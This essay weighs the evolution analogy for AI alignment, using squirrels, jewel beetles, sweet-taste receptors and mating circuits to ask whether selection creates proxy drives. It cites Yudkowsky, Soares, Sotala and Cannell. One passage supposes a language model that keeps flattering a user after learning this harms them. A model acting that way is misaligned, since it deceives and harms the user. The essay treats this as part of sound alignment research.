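The squirrel is the pessimists' standard example, and there is fair evidence that hoarding helped squirrels survive. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* reports that squirrels which recovered many stored seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season. The time females spent recovering food had no significant effect on whether they produced a spring litter, so the benefit seems to have come mainly through survival.

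It is harder to establish what the squirrel wants. Jacobs (1991) fed each squirrel 10 to 15 shelled hazelnuts before a trial, because squirrels don't store nuts until they have eaten enough. That rules out present hunger as the motive, but not future hunger. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* describes burying as innate in both red and grey squirrels, but squirrels can adjust how they do it. In *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, squirrels spent about 7.1 seconds covering a nut when other squirrels were present and 5.1 seconds when none were. The extra time makes sense if the point is to keep the nut, but an animal can also be skilful at something it wants to do for its own sake.

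Yudkowsky and Soares add that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of their nuts, mostly through what looks like forgetting. That loss is near the high end of the range given by Wildlife Online, which cites a recovery rate as high as 95% in one report and as low as 26% in years when trees produce a heavy crop. A squirrel that planned for winter but had a poor memory would lose nuts too, so the losses are weak evidence about squirrels' motives.

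The informed-agent test is hard to apply to a squirrel. An experimenter could fill a feeder every day, so that stored nuts made no difference, and watch whether the squirrel went on burying them. If it did, it might not care about the link between nuts and survival, or it might not know that the feeder would still be full in February. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody can tell the squirrel that the food will last.

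A squirrel with no concept of descendants can't learn that hoarding has stopped producing them. It also can't hoard as a calculated step towards having them, because a planner must be able to represent the goal of its plan. So whatever the squirrel pursues for its own sake is more immediate than reproductive success. It might be burying food, having a store, or eating a meal in January. If it is the meal, hoarding is an instrumental goal and the proxy drive is the desire to eat.

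Research on birds suggests the answer could vary with species and age. According to *Development of cognition in corvids*, young ravens and scrub-jays make the basic movements of storing, such as pushing objects into the ground, before they can retrieve a fully hidden item by themselves. At that age the movements can hardly be part of a plan to come back for food. But *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* describes earlier experiments in which jays stored more food where it would later be missing. One explanation is that they use their memory of past shortages to predict the next.

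### Beetles and beer bottles

In September 1981, in Dongara, Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw two male jewel beetles trying to mate with a beer bottle. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* explains that the males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large and flightless. The beetles and the bottle were both a glossy golden-brown, and bottles of other shades didn't attract the males.

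In a small follow-up experiment, reported in 1983, Gwynne and Rentz put four stubby beer bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that six males mounted the bottles and that none left "unless displaced by us". One stayed on while ants bit its genitals. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) notes that the bottles had long been dry, so beer wasn't the lure.

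The males' response to large, shiny brown objects presumably spread because such objects used to be females, and it persisted when bottles arrived. It is hard to tell whether the beetle pursues shiny brown objects for their own sake. It may want a female and take the bottle for one, like the man with the salt, or it may want to mount anything with the right colour and gloss, and have no further idea of a female that the bottle could fail to match. Gwynne and Rentz's title takes the first view, describing the males as mistaking stubbies for females.

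We can't use the informed-agent test to decide between these, because nobody can inform the beetle. Its persistence suggests a proxy drive, since an animal that could check its mistake might have given up when the ants arrived. But the beetle may have had no way to check, so the case is very good evidence of decoupling and weaker evidence of a proxy drive.

Both difficulties come from the animals' limited ability to represent things, so the best human cases compare better with AI than the squirrel or the beetle does. A language model can represent what its developers want, and someone can tell it that flattering a particular user will harm that user. If it flatters the user anyway, mistaken perception is a less likely explanation, though habit is still possible.

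### Whether evolution had a target

The definition refers to a target, which for evolution is usually inclusive fitness. Some critics of the analogy think it goes wrong here.

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Selection can't adjust what an animal does in a particular situation. It built mechanisms in the past, and those mechanisms now respond to the animal's present circumstances. Some do seek goals, but these are immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. If Susan salts her eggs, it is more useful to ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, than to ask how salt will increase her fitness. In their 1990 paper, they trace the confusion between executing adaptations and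 maximizing fitness to how easily people mistake evolution's apparent goal for the organism's own.

Pessimists about AI accept most of this. Yudkowsky, who is one of them, brought the phrase into the AI debate in an essay on Read the Sequences that applies it to taste buds. A comment in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* makes the related point that genes copy themselves successfully without making their bearers want to copy genes.

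Tooby and Cosmides think a goal such as having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. On this point they go further than the pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a squirrel with that goal is possible in principle. The impossibility claim looks too strong, at least for humans, because a person can adopt the goal, even if they pursue it badly.

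Kaj Sotala, who writes on psychology and AI, objects to the idea that fitness is the target of selection. On his view, selection favours traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and lets all the palest ones breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. In one generation, the pale version of the colour gene rises from 60% to 67.5% of copies. The pale version has the higher fitness, as would anything the breeder preferred, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than paleness.

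Sotala adds that the trait favoured in nature keeps changing. Soot from factories gave dark peppered moths an advantage over pale ones, and cleaner air reversed it. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. Bushes that evolve trunks shade their neighbours and spread, but once every plant is a tree, they shade one another and all produce less fruit than the bushes did.

He then argues that the example of humans supports the opposite conclusion. Selection favoured wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to look after them, among other things, and people still want all of these. If training an AI to care about human values is like selecting humans to care about their offspring, then evolution is weak evidence that the AI would keep caring.

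Pessimists can reasonably answer that dark and pale moths each spread when their colour kept them from being eaten. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, while a preference for either colour explains only one. With the breeder, the preference comes first and fitness follows from it. So in a sense natural selection consistently favours reproduction, even if nothing in nature intends it.

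They can also accept that human drives have lasted, since a proxy drive has to last to cause trouble. They worry that the same drive has different results in new conditions. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but they could not lead anyone to eradicate a disease until recently. Sotala replies that ancient people would have understood the motive and probably cheered. That is plausible, but it compares modern humans with earlier humans, who had much the same drives. In the AI case, the developers take the place of selection, and they would want to know whether the model's drives match their intentions, not whether an earlier version of the model would approve.

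### The species as the measure

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that evolution has something like a target and argues that humans hit it. He judges success at the level of the species, and puts humans at more than 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. In his view, individuals who don't want children don't undermine this argument, because selection works by having some individuals fail. He argues that evolution would really have failed if species had become intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out, but nobody has found evidence of this, such as the ruins of dinosaur cities. He also thinks that many people, such as nobles concerned with their bloodlines, have consciously wanted something close to fitness.

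Other participants discussing his post disputed the scoring. One, TekhneMakre, pointed out that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which needn't make the species more numerous. Suppose that carriers of a gene leave 5% more offspring than other animals, but that its spread harms everyone, cutting all offspring by 10% once every animal has it. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers still grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, so the gene takes over. If the population was stable before, each generation is then only 1.05 × 0.9, or 94.5%, as large as the last, so the species is dying out even though the gene has succeeded.

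Cannell answers that groups and species also compete, which tends to remove genes that ruin their hosts. TekhneMakre replies that this force is weak compared with competition between genes within a population. Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation as something that propagated its genetic basis better than the alternatives present in the population at the time, which fits TekhneMakre's reply.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the further problem that many targets fit the same history. Evolution so far looks equally like a search for more copies of DNA molecules or for more copies of the information in DNA, whatever stores it. If people one day uploaded their minds and gave up their bodies, the first measure could fall to zero while the second rose sharply. Whether someone judges the outcome a success therefore depends partly on which measure they pick.

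Cannell has a point on the narrower question of catastrophe, and Byrnes grants it. Humans today are far from failing to pass on their genes, and the fertility figures complicate this but don't overturn it. The absence of ruins from other intelligent species is weaker evidence, because there would also be none if such species were simply rare, and Cannell acknowledges that a species that had died out wouldn't be around to discuss it. But even if evolution had always avoided catastrophe, that wouldn't show that proxy drives are absent. People could want sex and sugar for their own sake and still multiply, as long as those wants led to enough children. Cannell's argument bears on how much damage proxy drives do, which matters a great deal for AI, but it leaves open whether selection produces them.

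### Without fitness as a goal

The pessimist's example works even if fitness is nobody's goal. We can instead compare each drive with the particular effect that made it spread. For the taste for sweetness, that effect was roughly getting energy, and for the kibbutz children's lack of interest, it was avoiding inbreeding. The woman with the sweetened drink knows that it contains no energy and wants it anyway. So selection for an outcome need not produce a desire for that outcome. Sotala accepts this but rejects the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to drift beyond recognition.

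A desire need not match the outcome that selection favoured, but it can be close. Selection favoured parents whose children survived, and most parents do want their children to survive. An optimist can fairly cite this, just as a pessimist can cite our taste for sugar. But Sotala's comparison between training an AI to care about people and selecting humans to care about offspring assumes that the training would produce caring. His breeder could see which moths were pale, whereas developers reward what a model does, whatever its motive.

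## Sweet taste as a change to inherited receptors and appetite

The taste for sweetness supports the pessimists' argument only if selection produced it by modifying receptors and appetites that animals already had. Biologists can check this in some detail because they know which receptor detects sugar, have traced its genes through several hundred million years of evolution, and have identified many of the changes that gave hummingbirds a new taste for sugar. They have also tested how well calorie-free sweeteners can replace sugar.

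### From the tongue to the reward system

Taste cells in the mouth detect sugar with a surface receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Each protein has a large outer section called the Venus flytrap domain because it can open and close. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* (Yoshida and Ninomiya, 2024) describes how sugar binds inside these domains and changes the receptor's shape. This activates gustducin, a signalling protein inside the cell, which starts a chain of reactions that releases stored calcium. The calcium opens a channel called TRPM5, the voltage across the cell's membrane shifts, and the cell fires.

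The cell then releases a chemical, ATP, that excites nearby nerve fibres. *Comprehensive New Insights into Sweet Taste Transmission Mechanisms and Detection Methods* describes how, in humans, three cranial nerves carry the signal to the brainstem, which passes it to the thalamus and then to the insula, a region of the cortex. Sweet taste also triggers the release of dopamine in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system. According to *Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification*, neurons active during hunger seem to make sucrose (table sugar) more appealing. Hormones also adjust the response to sweetness on the tongue itself. In mice, leptin, an appetite-curbing hormone from fat cells, weakens taste cells' response to sweet substances.

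Little of this machinery is specific to sugar. The receptors for bitter and savoury tastes also act through gustducin (Antinucci and Risso, 2017, *A Matter of Taste*). So a mutation that changes which molecules fit a receptor could give an animal a taste for a different food without altering any later step.

### Gains and losses

Antinucci and Risso trace the T1R genes back to before the ancestors of land vertebrates separated from those of most living fish, around 400 million years ago. Most vertebrates still have three of them. T1R2 and T1R3 form the sweet receptor, while T1R1 and T1R3 form the savoury (umami) receptor, which detects amino acids, the building blocks of protein.

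Taste receptor genes have changed along with diets. Cats, lions, tigers and cheetahs have a broken copy of the T1R2 gene and are indifferent to sugar. Spotted hyenas, several seals and vampire bats also lack a working copy. An animal that eats only meat gains little from tasting sugar, so selection presumably stopped weeding out mutations that broke the receptor. Giant pandas, which live on bamboo, kept T1R2 and lost T1R1. Grass carp, which eat small animals when young and plants as adults, gained extra copies of T1R2. *Expansion of sweet taste receptor genes in grass carp* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports six working copies, whereas most fish have two or three.

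Diet doesn't explain every case, though. Ferrets eat meat but have an intact T1R2 gene, while horses eat plants but lack one. Vampire bats lost theirs even though blood contains sugar. Carnivorous sticklebacks have eight copies, more than the plant-eating grass carp.

Birds descend from meat-eating dinosaurs, and their ancestors lost T1R2. *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds* (Baldwin, Toda and colleagues, 2014) reports that the genomes of ten bird species contain the genes that normally flank T1R2, but not T1R2 itself. Alligators, which are among birds' closest living relatives, still have it. As expected, chickens show no preference for sugar. But hummingbirds live mainly on nectar and strongly prefer sugar water to plain water, so they must detect sugar in some other way.

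### How hummingbirds came to taste sugar

Baldwin and colleagues took the genes for T1R1 and T1R3, the two proteins that form the savoury receptor, from three birds and put them into cultured cells that gave off light when the receptor was active. The birds were Anna's hummingbird, the chicken and the chimney swift, an insect-eater from the group most closely related to hummingbirds. The chicken and swift receptors responded to the amino acids alanine and serine, but not to sugars at any concentration the researchers tried. The hummingbird receptor responded to sucrose, glucose and fructose, but only when the cells had both proteins, so hummingbirds taste sugar with a modified savoury receptor.

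To find out which changes mattered, the researchers built chimeric receptors from hummingbird and chicken parts. When they gave the hummingbird's T1R3 a chicken's flytrap domain, the receptor responded to amino acids instead of sugars. The receptor is itself made of amino acids, and putting back a stretch of 109 from the hummingbird's version restored the response to sucrose. Within that stretch, changing 19 scattered amino acids together was enough, but smaller sets of these changes did not have the same effect.

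The full change involved more than these 19 links, because the chimeric receptors still had the hummingbird's T1R1 and the rest of its T1R3. When the researchers paired the hummingbird's T1R3 with a chicken's T1R1, the receptor responded more strongly to amino acids than to sugars. The experiment doesn't show that all 19 changes were needed before a bird benefited, because it compared two living species and not the steps between them.

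In *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off*, Cockburn, Ko and colleagues (2022) used the genes of living birds to infer the receptors of extinct ancestors, then made those receptors in cells. The common ancestor of swifts and hummingbirds had a receptor that responded only to amino acids, while the ancestor of all living hummingbirds had one that responded strongly to both amino acids and sugars. The new response therefore appeared at least 22 million years ago, but after hummingbirds separated from swifts, which happened at least 42 million years ago. When the researchers swapped parts between the two ancestral receptors, they found that five amino acid positions in the flytrap domain of T1R3 and a separate region of T1R1 were important for the response to the sweetener sucralose.

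The hummingbird taste receptor still responded to amino acids when it first began responding to sugar. Cockburn and colleagues tested receptors from eight living hummingbird species and found that most still responded to several amino acids. The saw-billed hermit's responses were about as strong as those of the ancestral receptors, while the giant hummingbird's were much weaker. The researchers infer that the balance shifted gradually towards sugar, perhaps because sensitivity to sugar was more useful.

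Wild hummingbirds also find some amino acids attractive. In the Santa Monica Mountains of California, Cockburn and colleagues offered them a choice between water and an amino acid solution. At 1.5 moles per litre, the birds took longer drinks of alanine, serine and glycine than of water. These three amino acids activate the receptor most strongly. Proline, which doesn't activate it, was no more attractive than water. At 0.5 moles per litre, the birds took a few long drinks of serine but showed no clear preference for it. Most nectars contain less than a thirtieth of that concentration, so amino acids alone probably don't draw birds to flowers. Small amounts do, however, strengthen the receptor's response to sugar. The researchers suggest that hummingbirds may experience sugar and amino acids as a single pleasant taste.

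Baldwin and colleagues had already tested whether hummingbirds would accept erythritol, which activates the receptor but supplies no energy. Captive ruby-throated hummingbirds drank it as readily as sucrose. They much preferred sucrose to aspartame, which is sweet to humans but doesn't activate the hummingbird receptor. This test used only three or four birds, but wild Anna's hummingbirds behaved the same way. Birds that tried plain water gave up within three or four licks, about a quarter of a second, so they were probably judging by taste and not by the effects of digestion.

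Sucralose was an exception, because it activates the hummingbird receptor but wild birds rejected it, even mixed with sucrose, and often shook their heads or spat. Hummingbirds react the same way to bitter plant compounds, so sucralose may taste bitter to them too. A bird's appetite therefore depends on more than this receptor, even within the first second of drinking.

### What kind of change this was

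The hummingbird's change is best described as relinking, one of the four kinds described earlier. Its ancestors presumably already had a drive to swallow food that activated the savoury receptor. Mutations added sugar as a second trigger for that drive. Some species later became less sensitive to amino acids, which was a change of threshold. The cat's loss of T1R2 removed a trigger without replacing it.

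The hummingbird's sugar-binding receptor is a new molecule, but the bird's response when its taste cells fire seems not to have changed. Stephen Liberles, one of the senior researchers on the 2014 study, said in Harvard Medical School's *sweet feat* that a change in a single receptor can change behaviour. But the evidence that the steps after the receptor stayed the same is indirect. Cockburn and colleagues did not trace the hummingbird's nerves. They rely on what is known about other animals, in which the type of taste cell that fires largely determines the taste.

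Whether this counts as reweighting also depends on whether one looks at genes or drives. Once each mutation had arisen, its share in the population grew, which is reweighting in the strict sense. But in each bird that inherited the mutations, they connected an old drive to a new food. So even if an optimist is right that a process only changes the shares of existing variants, that process may still direct drives at new things.

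Hummingbirds are better evidence for the pessimists than humans are. Humans inherited a working sweet receptor from very distant ancestors, so selection may have done little more in us than maintain and tune it. In hummingbirds, selection demonstrably changed an inherited savoury receptor to detect sugar, and the result was an attraction that erythritol can satisfy without feeding the bird. *The avian taste system* (Niknafs, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same receptor separately evolved to detect sugar in songbirds, which make up almost half of living bird species. Baldwin and colleagues think the mammalian sweet receptor probably also came from an amino acid receptor, much earlier in vertebrate history.

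But the ancestral bird's attraction to amino acids was presumably already a proxy for nourishing food. If so, linking that attraction to sugars gave an existing proxy drive a new object, rather than turning a desire for nourishment itself into a desire for a taste.

### Mice without a sweet receptor

Experiments on mice show how much of the appetite for sugar depends on sweetness. In a short lick test, a mouse has a few seconds to drink, too little time for digestion to affect its choice. In a two-bottle test, it can drink from either bottle for a day or two, and researchers measure how much it takes from each.

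*Sugar-induced cephalic-phase insulin release is mediated by a T1r2+T1r3-independent taste transduction pathway* describes a lick test with five-second trials. Normal mice licked strong solutions of glucose, fructose and sucrose 30 to 35 times per trial, and water only 8 to 12 times. Mice without T1R3, which is part of the sweet receptor, licked all three sugars at about the same low rate as water. The immediate attraction to sugar therefore seems to depend on that receptor.

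In the longer tests, removing T1R2 or T1R3 reduced mice's preference for artificial sweeteners more than their preference for sugars. Yoshida and Ninomiya's review of the experiments reports that mice lacking either protein showed no preference for acesulfame K, saccharin or sucralose, but still preferred sucrose and glucose to water, especially at high concentrations, although usually less strongly than normal mice. In *Allelic variation of the Tas1r3 taste receptor gene affects sweet taste responsiveness*, mice without T1R3 matched normal mice in their preference for solutions of 8 to 16% sucrose but had a weaker preference for saccharin.

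Smell doesn't seem to explain the remaining preference for sugar, because mice without T1R3 kept it after surgeons removed their olfactory bulbs. Some taste cells also have a second way to detect sugar, by taking in glucose through transporter proteins and breaking it down for energy, which makes the cells fire. This may contribute, but it evidently isn't enough to make a mouse lick sugar eagerly in the first five seconds. Digestion matters a great deal, and the two-bottle test gives the mouse time to digest what it drinks.

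### Sugar sensing in the gut

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, offered mice a bottle of glucose and a bottle of acesulfame K, at concentrations the mice initially found about equally attractive. Their preference shifted sharply toward glucose within a day, and after two days they drank almost entirely from that bottle. Mice without a sweet receptor made the same switch, so the switch can't have depended on sweetness.

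The researchers traced the switch to a pathway from the gut to the brain. Glucose in the intestine excited neurons in the vagus nerve, which passed the signal to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a part of the brainstem that also receives taste signals. Acesulfame K had almost no effect on the glucose-sensitive neurons. When the researchers used a toxin to block the output of the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar, mice still chose glucose or acesulfame K over water, but they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener. Liking sweetness and learning to prefer sugar therefore depend on partly separate circuits.

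Tan and colleagues also created a preference by activating the sugar-responsive neurons directly. They gave mice a choice between cherry and grape drinks, one sweeter than the other, and then added a drug to the less sweet drink. Preference for that drink rose from 18% to 61% in mice engineered so that the drug excited these neurons, but stayed at around 20% in ordinary mice. So learning can also link a drive to a new target, since within two days the engineered mice came to seek out a flavour they had mostly ignored.

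Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, ran a similar test with sucralose. They studied neuropod cells, which sit in the lining of the upper intestine and connect directly to the vagus nerve. These cells respond to both sugar and sucralose, but they signal sugar with glutamate and sucralose with ATP.

To test whether the cells affected what mice chose, Buchanan and colleagues engineered mice whose cells could be silenced by light from a flexible optical fibre implanted in the gut. The mice had already developed a stable preference for sucrose over sucralose. When the light silenced the cells, sucrose made up about 59% of what the mice drank, compared with 91% for ordinary littermates under the same light. The total amount they drank hardly changed, and their preference for sucrose returned in later tests without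 the light. In another experiment, blocking glutamate signals in the gut cut the preference for sucrose from 82% to 44%.

The exact route to the brain is less certain. *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. There may be more than one pathway, but the main finding, that mice can learn to tell sugar from sweetener without tasting either, doesn't depend on the vagus being the only one.

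The gut's response to sugar also relies on a proxy for calories, though this proxy is closer to nutrition than sweetness is, and ordinary sweeteners don't trigger it. The response depends on SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose from the gut into the cells of its lining. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that in mice without SGLT1, no vagal neurons responded to sugar in the gut. Tan and colleagues found that normal mice also came to prefer a modified form of glucose that SGLT1 carries but the body can't use for energy. The mice didn't develop this preference for fructose, which supplies energy but isn't carried by SGLT1.

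### How good an example sucralose is

People who treat evolution as a warning about AI often cite sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. It is a sound example of a proxy. Sucralose binds to the same pocket of the human sweet receptor as most natural sweeteners, according to *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors*. Normal mice prefer it to water, and people may choose it knowing it has almost no calories.

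But appetite responds to more than sweetness. In the experiments, mice with access to both sugar and sucralose learn to prefer sugar, because it produces a gut signal that sucralose doesn't. Normal mice still prefer a sweetener to plain water, even after a day or two of access, so they choose against the sweetener mainly when sugar is available.

The evidence from humans is more limited. Buchanan and colleagues grew tissue from one donor's intestine and found that sucrose made it release glutamate, while sucralose did not. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* describes brain imaging in which glucose produced a rapid, strong response in the hypothalamus and sucralose only a brief one. But *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the rodent findings don't establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat. Tan and colleagues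 say that sweeteners have done little to reduce people's sugar consumption or cravings. We would expect this if the human gut works like a mouse's, but habit, price and advertising could also help explain it.

An optimist can fairly say that selection did better than the sucralose example suggests, since animals also have sensors in the gut that provide information about what they have eaten. A pessimist can reply that refined sugar is a better example. It activates both the tongue's receptors and the gut's sensors, and it supplies real energy, so neither can distinguish it from the food that made them useful. According to Tan and colleagues, the average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s, compared with more than 100 today. For most Americans today, the extra energy doesn't help them survive or reproduce, and large amounts make them ill.

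## Sexual motivation, inherited circuits and contraception

The sex drive is the pessimists' other main example, and contraception clearly shows that people can satisfy it without reproducing. Their argument also requires that selection shaped the drive by adjusting mechanisms animals already had. Biologists have compared the brain circuits behind mating in many living species, and have switched parts of those circuits on and off. Nobody has reconstructed the history of sexual desire mutation by mutation, as biologists partly did for the hummingbird's taste for sugar.

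### A network that vertebrates share

Two overlapping brain systems produce much of the sexual motivation in vertebrates. The social behaviour network includes several parts of the hypothalamus, such as the preoptic area at its front. It responds to sex hormones and regulates mating, aggression and parental care. The mesolimbic reward system runs from the ventral tegmental area, whose cells release dopamine, to regions such as the nucleus accumbens, and it affects what an animal will work to get. *Evolution of a Vertebrate Social Decision-Making Network* (O'Connell and Hofmann, 2012) treats the two as one larger network.

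They reviewed decades of published images of brain tissue from 88 species of fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. For each of 12 brain regions, they recorded whether ten gene products were present, including receptors for sex hormones and dopamine. They then placed the results on the vertebrate family tree and calculated the smallest number of changes that could explain them. Land vertebrates and ray-finned fishes last shared an ancestor about 450 million years ago, and on this measure the preoptic area hasn't changed since. The striatum, which helps to process rewards and control movement, changed most, with an average of 0.7 changes per gene product. *Neuroendocrine Mechanisms Underlying Non-breeding Aggression* (Quintana, Jalabert and colleagues, 2021) adds that the network shows similar activity in similar social situations across these groups.

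The measure is coarse, though, because it records only presence or absence, so a region could lose most of its receptors without the score changing. Regions of a fish's brain that have mammalian names also aren't always exact counterparts of the mammalian regions. O'Connell and Hofmann left out the prefrontal cortex, which is very important for human planning, because its counterpart in other vertebrates is unclear.

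Experiments on the preoptic area give more direct evidence. *Motivational Drive in Non-copulating and Socially Monogamous Mammals* (Portillo and Paredes, 2019) reports that damage to both sides of this brain region stops copulation in male fish, lizards, snakes, quail, rats, cats, dogs and rhesus monkeys, among other animals. Male rats with this damage can still have erections, but they spend less time pursuing females and no longer prefer the smell of a receptive female to that of an unreceptive one. The damage therefore seems to reduce their desire to mate as well as their ability to do so.

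### From the preoptic area to reward

Nirao Shah's group at Stanford traced part of the circuit in male mice. The mice were virgins that hadn't seen a female since weaning, so they can't have acquired the circuit by mating. When a male recognises a female, cells in a neighbouring region release a chemical, substance P, onto a small group of preoptic neurons. Goldman (2023), in *Stanford Medicine scientists locate key brain circuit*, reports that males tried to mate with inanimate objects when the researchers activated those preoptic neurons directly. Activation also made males that had just ejaculated start again within a second if a female was there, instead of after the usual five days. When the researchers silenced the neurons, males didn't mate at all, although nothing else about them noticeably changed.

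These neurons connect to one region important for movement and another important for pleasure. Chung-ha Davis's 2023 thesis, *A neural circuit for male sexual behavior and reward*, reports that activating them released dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens. According to *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior*, a male's dopamine release rises during normal mating and peaks at ejaculation. Conception happens later, inside the female, so the male gets the reward whether or not mating produces offspring.

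Iyilikci, Balthazart and Ball (2017), in *Medial Preoptic Regulation of the Ventral Tegmental Area*, tested whether the link between the preoptic area and the reward system matters for sexual desire in male Japanese quail. Each half of the brain has its own preoptic nucleus and its own ventral tegmental area, which is part of the reward system. The researchers used a drug to shut down the preoptic nucleus in one half and the ventral tegmental area in the other, so that neither half had both regions working. Males took longer to approach a female behind a transparent panel, but once they could reach her they copulated about as often as before. Shutting down both regions in the same half had little effect. Only eight birds had correctly placed implants, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that seeking a mate and mating depend on partly different connections.

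The same region can also have opposite effects in the two sexes. *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles* reports that in female mice, some preoptic neurons become active after the male ejaculates and stay active, which lowers the female's interest in mating. A region can therefore stay in the same place in the brain for hundreds of millions of years while its function varies considerably.

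### A new attachment in voles

Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while their close relatives, meadow voles, live alone and mate with several partners. Prairie voles have many more V1a receptors than meadow voles in the ventral pallidum, a part of the reward system. These receptors respond to vasopressin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain.

Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, used a virus to put extra copies of the prairie vole's receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of 11 male meadow voles. This raised the amount of receptor there to about three times the level in control males. Each male lived with a receptive female for 24 hours, then had three hours in which he could huddle with her or with a stranger. All 11 huddled more with their partner than with the stranger. So did 12 of the 20 control males, a split that chance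 could explain.

The new preference depended on existing dopamine D2 receptors, which have a broadly similar distribution in the two species. When the researchers blocked these receptors before pairing, the treated males no longer preferred their partners. Lim and colleagues suggest that the vasopressin V1a receptor helps the brain associate the reward of sex with one female's smell. If so, this is relinking, because a particular individual comes to trigger an existing reward. Meadow voles already have some V1a receptors in that region, and the experiment only added more, so strengthening one component can evidently relink a drive.

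*Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* describes the reverse experiment, in which reducing the receptor in the ventral pallidum of male prairie voles eliminated their preference for a partner. But other species may have become monogamous in other ways. Phelps, Okhovat and Berrio (2017) report in *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor* that receptor levels in this region didn't reliably predict the mating system in seven species of deer mice.

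*Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* reports that prairie voles engineered to lack the receptor for oxytocin, a related hormone, still came to prefer their partners. Drug experiments had suggested that the voles needed this receptor to bond. Masoumparast, Fiset and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, suggest that other systems may compensate when an animal has lacked the receptor all its life.

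Bonding probably spread among prairie voles because it helped males reproduce. In field studies that Phelps and colleagues describe, paired males sired more young than single ones, although about a quarter of all young had a father from outside the pair. The studies counted embryos, and Ophir (2017) cautions in *Navigating Monogamy* that this leaves out whether the young survived and bred. The male himself seeks contact with his partner, presumably without knowing that it leads to more descendants.

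Male meadow voles given the extra receptors approached pups sooner and stayed near them longer, but by the usual measures they were no better as fathers. They retrieved pups no faster and spent no more time licking, grooming or huddling with them. Attachment to a mate and care for young therefore seem to depend on partly separate circuits.

### One switch for courtship in flies

The fruit fly *Drosophila* shows a similar pattern, despite having a very different brain. In males, a group of brain cells called P1 neurons combines signals from several senses and sets the level of sexual arousal. In *A modular circuit architecture coordinates the diversification of courtship strategies in Drosophila*, Coleman, Morantte and colleagues (2023) activated these neurons in males of two species. The males then persistently chased females of other species they would otherwise have found unattractive.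 Earlier experiments had found that P1 neurons promote courtship in two more species.

The neurons have the same role in all four species, but different signals excite them. *D. melanogaster* females carry a pheromone, 7,11-HD, that their males lack. In *D. simulans* and *D. yakuba*, both sexes carry mainly 7-tricosene (7-T).

| Species | Main compound on females | Effect of 7-T on males | P1 response to touching own females |
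|---|---|---|---|
| *D. melanogaster* | 7,11-HD | discourages courtship | strong |
| *D. simulans* | 7-T | none apparent | none |
| *D. yakuba* | 7-T | encourages courtship | strong |

*D. simulans* males probably rely mostly on sight and soon lose a female who walks away in the dark, whereas *D. yakuba* males can keep following her. *D. yakuba* males largely ignored *D. melanogaster* females engineered to make no pheromones, but pursued them in the dark once the researchers coated them with the pheromone 7-T.

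Coleman and colleagues found changes at two points in the *D. yakuba* circuit. The type of foreleg sensory cell that detects 7,11-HD in *D. melanogaster* males detects 7-T in *D. yakuba*, and its signal goes to one particular group of P1 neurons. The *D. simulans* circuit differs from that of *D. melanogaster* mainly in the central brain. *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition* (Farnworth and Montgomery, 2024) reports that the response there to a courtship pheromone changed from excitation to inhibition, while the number of cells stayed much the same.

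The *D. yakuba* change is a clear case of relinking, and it can lead males to court the wrong species. They courted *D. simulans* females as vigorously as their own, since females of both species carry 7-T. The two species probably evolved in different places, so an ancestral *D. yakuba* male would rarely have met a *D. simulans* female. As with the beetles and the bottles, though, the male may simply be mistaking her for a female of his own species.

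### A movement that one species never uses

Females of another species, *D. santomea*, spread their wings to accept a courting male, and he can't mate without this signal. *D. melanogaster* females don't naturally do this, but both species have matching groups of neurons that carry commands from the brain towards the wings. *From neurons to novelty* (Brand and Coleman, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers activated these neurons, and females of both species spread their wings.

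*D. melanogaster* females therefore have the wiring for a signal they never give. If the ancestors of *D. santomea* had the same wiring, selection could have produced the signal by changing when those neurons fire, without building a new pathway to the wings. Brand and Coleman mention a second hidden ability in *D. melanogaster* females, which perform the male's courtship behaviour when researchers activate certain sex-specific neurons.

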